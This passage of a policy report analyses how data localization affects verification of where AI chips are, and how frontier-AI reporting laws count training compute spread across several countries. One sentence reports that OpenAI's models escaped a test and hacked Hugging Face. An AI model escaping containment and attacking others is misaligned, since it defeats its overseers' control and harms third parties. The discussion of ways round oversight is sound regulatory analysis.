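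Each additional country can also refuse to admit inspectors. The American agents who visited Megaspeed went in with Singapore's police and would have had no right to enter without Singapore's consent. A government that has adopted localization to keep foreign authorities away from its data may be especially unwilling to let American officials into a data center. The US government can make access a condition of supplying the chips, as it may have done in the Gulf.

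Timed signals avoid the need for a visit, but a host government could classify them as restricted data. The reply contains only the chip's identity, a random number and a signature. Fleet Intelligence collects more because it also monitors how well the chips are running. Under the EU's proposed cloud law, a sovereign cloud might have to keep such telemetry in Europe. Laws against handing records abroad could also cover the operator's logs. Governments would have less reason to object to a separate tool that answered location requests and collected no other data.

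Tracking would be hardest with a local operator in a country that rejects both inspectors and foreign signals, because none of the three listed methods would work. The department might still be able to accept an audit by the host country's own regulator under its power to approve other methods. That would avoid a conflict over sovereignty, but the department would have to rely on the host to report honestly.

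Localization could make other parts of verification easier. A location check compares a chip's measured position with its declared one, and a data centre built to comply with a localization law has to be at a known address. Its customers also need it to stay there. A bank that must process its records in India can't let its cloud provider move the servers to Dubai for a few months, so a chip that moves without explanation should stand out more.

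When cloud companies build regions in more countries, they also create more places to put trusted servers. The follow-up to Lehdonvirta and colleagues' census found 225 cloud regions, and a rented machine in one of them could time responses from chips in a nearby data centre. More regions would make this timing more accurate in the places where localization had added chips. The US government might not trust a server controlled by a Chinese company or an uncooperative host, but American companies run many of these regions.

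The optimists' strongest argument is that data regulators may also want to verify where chips are. A bank supervisor in Mumbai who wants to know where a model processed customer records needs to know, in part, where the chips are. If the chips signed their replies to a trusted server in India, the supervisor could use those replies to check that the bank's data had stayed in the country, and an American official could use them to check that the chips had stayed there too. The Indian government could run the server itself and tell the Americans only whether each chip had passed.

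The two checks wouldn't cover the same chips, though. The supervisor needs to check only machines that handle regulated data, while an export official has to account for every chip in the shipment, including those that train models on public web text. The supervisor would also need to connect each customer's work to particular chips, which a location check doesn't do. If timing is too coarse to tell Bahrain from Khobar, the export official couldn't use it to confirm which country a chip is in, and a Saudi regulator couldn't use it to prove that data had stayed in Saudi Arabia.

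## Reporting training runs that span several countries

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but not that anyone is training a frontier model on it. To learn about training, governments mostly rely on reports from developers. When a developer spreads one training run over several countries, a reporting law normally counts the whole run, because the duty falls on whoever trained the model, wherever the data centres are. Data localization therefore interferes less with reporting than with audits or customer records. It causes more trouble when a government wants to check a report, or when a developer sells nothing in the country that has the law.

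### Who has to report

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's 2025 guidelines tell developers to estimate the total before the main run starts, so the notice can arrive months before the model is finished. A developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users.

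These duties depend on where the developer sells the model. If a developer trained a model in a Portuguese data centre but offered it only in Brazil, the Act would apparently require no notice, even though the chips were in the EU.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither definition mentions where the computers are.

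SB 53 uses training compute to decide which developers must comply, but it doesn't require them to report that a run has begun, how much compute it uses or which data centres they are using. They must publish a short report when they release a frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Those summaries are the state's only routine source of information about unreleased models.

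New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so either developing or using a model in the state can bring it under the Act. Its compute and revenue thresholds match California's. Davis Polk notes that developers will have to file disclosures, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's financial regulator will have broad power to write the detailed rules.

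The penalties are small compared with the cost of a frontier run, so developers probably worry more about bad publicity than about fines. Amendments signed in March 2026 cut New York's maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. At $2 per chip-hour, the H100s for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million.

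Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These state laws could face federal challenges, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

President Biden's 2023 executive order required federal reporting by developers planning training runs above 10²⁶ operations and by owners of very large computing clusters. The threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s in one data centre. Owners had to report a cluster's location and total computing power, which is the main exception to the rule that reporting duties follow the developer. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished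 the regulation when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

China, India and the Gulf states do not appear to have a general requirement that companies report training runs above a set amount of compute. China's registration requirement for public chatbots applies regardless of how much compute was used in training, although Heim and colleagues listed China in 2024 among the governments trying to impose new reporting requirements on AI companies. India's delayed consultation paper could lead to a reporting requirement. In the Gulf, any reports about training are probably required by the unpublished terms of American chip licences and sent to the US government.

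### One model trained in four countries

Suppose a developer rents data centres in Portugal, India, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia to train one model. Each site contributes 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which takes about 1,290 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization. Each operator sees a run well below 10²⁵. The developer, however, has used

4 sites × (4 × 10²⁴) = 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

and must notify the Commission if it plans to offer the model in the EU.

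| Law | Threshold | Who must comply | Does it cover this run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | A developer that places the model on the EU market | **Yes** |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Whoever trained the model, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | No |
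| US federal order, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster of 10²⁰ operations a second | The developer, or the cluster's owner | No |

If all four contributions were ten times larger, the model would pass the American thresholds too, and both state laws would count the total. The developer couldn't avoid these rules by moving the later stages of training to a fifth country. SB 53 expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

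Fine-tuning by another company is harder to classify. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the four-site model, that threshold is about 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A hospital group that fine-tuned the model with 6 × 10²¹ operations would be far below that threshold.

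SB 53 may not cover some models trained by more than one company. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it to a software company, which adds 4 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁶, is above the law's threshold of 10²⁶. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and on the plainest reading neither company has used enough. A court might disagree, because the law counts the original training run as part of a model's compute. The EU rule is clearer here. The start-up is already above the EU threshold of 10²⁵, and the software company has used more than a third of the original compute, so both have duties.

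### Checking the total against operators' records

A regulator who doubts the developer's figure can start with the invoices. Each site in the example supplied about 2.8 million chip-hours. Running at peak speed for all that time, the chips could have performed at most 10²⁵ operations per site, or 4 × 10²⁵ in total. (This assumes 16-bit numbers. An H100 can perform twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and the laws count both kinds equally.)

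Suppose the developer reports only 0.9 × 10²⁵, just under the EU threshold. That would mean it ran the chips at 22.5% of their peak, which is low for a competent developer. The report might still be true, since slow links between the sites could have left chips idle, and some of the chip-hours might have gone into failed runs or experiments. The invoices justify asking more questions, but they don't prove that the developer lied.

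The regulator can also estimate the total from the model's size and the number of training tokens, with the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. If the developer's logs show 200 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion tokens, the total is again 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's guidelines allow either method if the estimate is accurate to within about 30%. An estimate 30% too low would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, still above the threshold.

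To use the invoices, the regulator has to know which operators were involved. The AI Act's list of technical documentation includes training compute and training time, but not the names or locations of the data centres. The Commission can ask a developer for additional information, and it would be sensible to request a list of sites routinely.

The Commission could also ask the developer for a signed statement of chip-hours from each operator. The Commission has little power to make a Saudi or Indian operator answer directly, but any customer can ask for its own bill. This avoids much of the legal trouble that a KYC request causes, because the developer is handing over its own records as a condition of selling in Europe. Chinese law might still be an obstacle if the records were in China and a foreign enforcement agency requested them.

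Signed statements can't reveal a site that the developer leaves out. Regulators can only find such a site with information, such as the coded customer totals described earlier, from operators that the developer doesn't control. Heim and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that neither the American order nor the AI Act, then still a proposal, had developed practical tools such as random spot checks.

California may move further in this direction. *Trust but Verify* (GovAI, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own safety practices while public bodies check what they claim. Those bodies currently have no compute figure to check, because developers don't have to disclose one. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked for a stronger version after its models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the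 hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. If the final law allowed it, an auditor present during training could see which clusters were taking part.

### Do thresholds still find the frontier?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

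This is a serious problem for the American state laws. Under SB 53, a Claude model below the threshold is not a frontier model, so Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report for it or report safety incidents involving it. The law only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models had passed 10²⁶, and a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that the largest Claude models may well have done so. The discussion also notes that Anthropic's figures include post-training, so a missing stage can't explain the result.

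In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick on Simon Willison's blog. Later models probably were bigger, but many didn't need 10²⁶ operations because methods had improved.

The EU's threshold is more likely to cover these models. Kaplan's statement doesn't show how many used more than 10²⁵, though, and the EU threshold has the same weakness over a longer period. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the rate assumed earlier, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in late 2023, when the federal order set its threshold, would by late 2026 need

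10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations

which is below the EU's threshold as well.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains part of the change. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a more capable model. Developers now also improve models through reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. A law that counts only the small model's own training misses most of the compute behind that model's abilities.

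A government could lower its threshold to keep up, but then it would receive far more reports. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Kaplan's disclosure makes the 10²⁶ range look rather high, unless growth in training compute speeds up again. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest run so far. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

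A moving threshold suits a government that wants to follow the leading developers but works badly for one worried about a particular dangerous ability, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for that ability falls. It also requires someone to know the size of the largest run. If public estimates are too high, as Kaplan says they have been for Claude, a regulator relying on them would set the threshold too high and miss models it meant to cover.

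*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the best defence of the present approach. It recommends using compute as a first filter to trigger notification and closer study, and using other measures to decide what a developer must do next. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an outsider can partly check the estimate. This is still a good reason to have a compute threshold, but it does little to justify exempting every model below it.

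### Triggers based on ability or company size

Laws could instead depend on what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. A more efficient training method lowers the loss without using more compute, so a loss threshold would cover the models that a compute threshold misses. The result would also be the same whether the developer trained the model in one country or four.

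Kaplan supports working on shared measures but points out that pre-training loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Direct tests of dangerous abilities avoid this problem, but a developer can't run them until the model exists, so the notice would come later.

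Loss and ability tests are also harder to check from outside. An operator knows how many chip-hours it sold but not what loss the customer reached. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions, taking into account whether someone other than the developer could verify who is covered.

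Revenue is much easier to verify than compute. California and New York use it only to identify large companies among those that have already passed the compute threshold. If they dropped the compute test for general-purpose developers with revenue above $500 million, the laws would cover every new Claude model. They would also cover some unremarkable models from rich companies and miss a well-funded start-up or a state laboratory that sells nothing.

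Another option is to count all of a company's compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the chip-hours and purpose of every job, including serving, so that outsiders can check whether the companies have slowed their research. Such a log would include all four sites in the example, and the serving clusters that localization laws encourage. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%, which would be accurate enough to check a slowdown. But for a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, a 6% error would be 60,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in seven weeks.

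A law aimed only at the best-known companies would also leave out a great deal of hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced American developers together use less than half of the world's AI compute, which totals about 20 million H100 equivalents. Much of the rest is used for ordinary services, but a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need only a tiny part of it.

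### Developers that stay out of the market

The EU has authority over foreign developers mainly because they want European customers. If a state-backed company in India trained a model on the country's shared chips and sold it only to Indian ministries and banks, the AI Act wouldn't apply. SB 53's definitions might cover the company if the run were large enough, but California would have little practical means of enforcing the law. The US government's November rule on remote access wouldn't require a licence either, since the customer isn't Chinese. Only the Indian government could demand a report.

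Localization makes such developers somewhat more likely. Rules that keep public and financial data in the country create customers for domestic AI services, and a sovereign cloud can give a local developer somewhere to train models. A government can afford a large training run. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, a little over 1% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget.

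This gap is probably small for now, because most leading developers want foreign users. Even Moonshot, which the White House says trained Kimi K3 in Thailand, makes its models available abroad. If the training took more than 10²⁵ operations and Moonshot offers the model in the EU, the Act applies to Moonshot as it would to a French company. However, the EU would find it harder to collect a fine from a Beijing company with few European assets.

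Host governments could close the gap by requiring reports from developers who train on their territory, regardless of where those developers sell. Some governments may resist a US-led scheme. Bernabei and colleagues mention that France's AI Commission criticized the 2023 American order for strengthening American dominance, and they expect countries with young AI industries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, to be wary of joining.

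A territorial duty would also need a low threshold. If the developer in the four-site example avoided the EU market, India and the other three host countries would each see a run of 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations per customer would catch all four parts. Each host could require the developer to declare the whole model's compute, and the hosts could compare the declarations.
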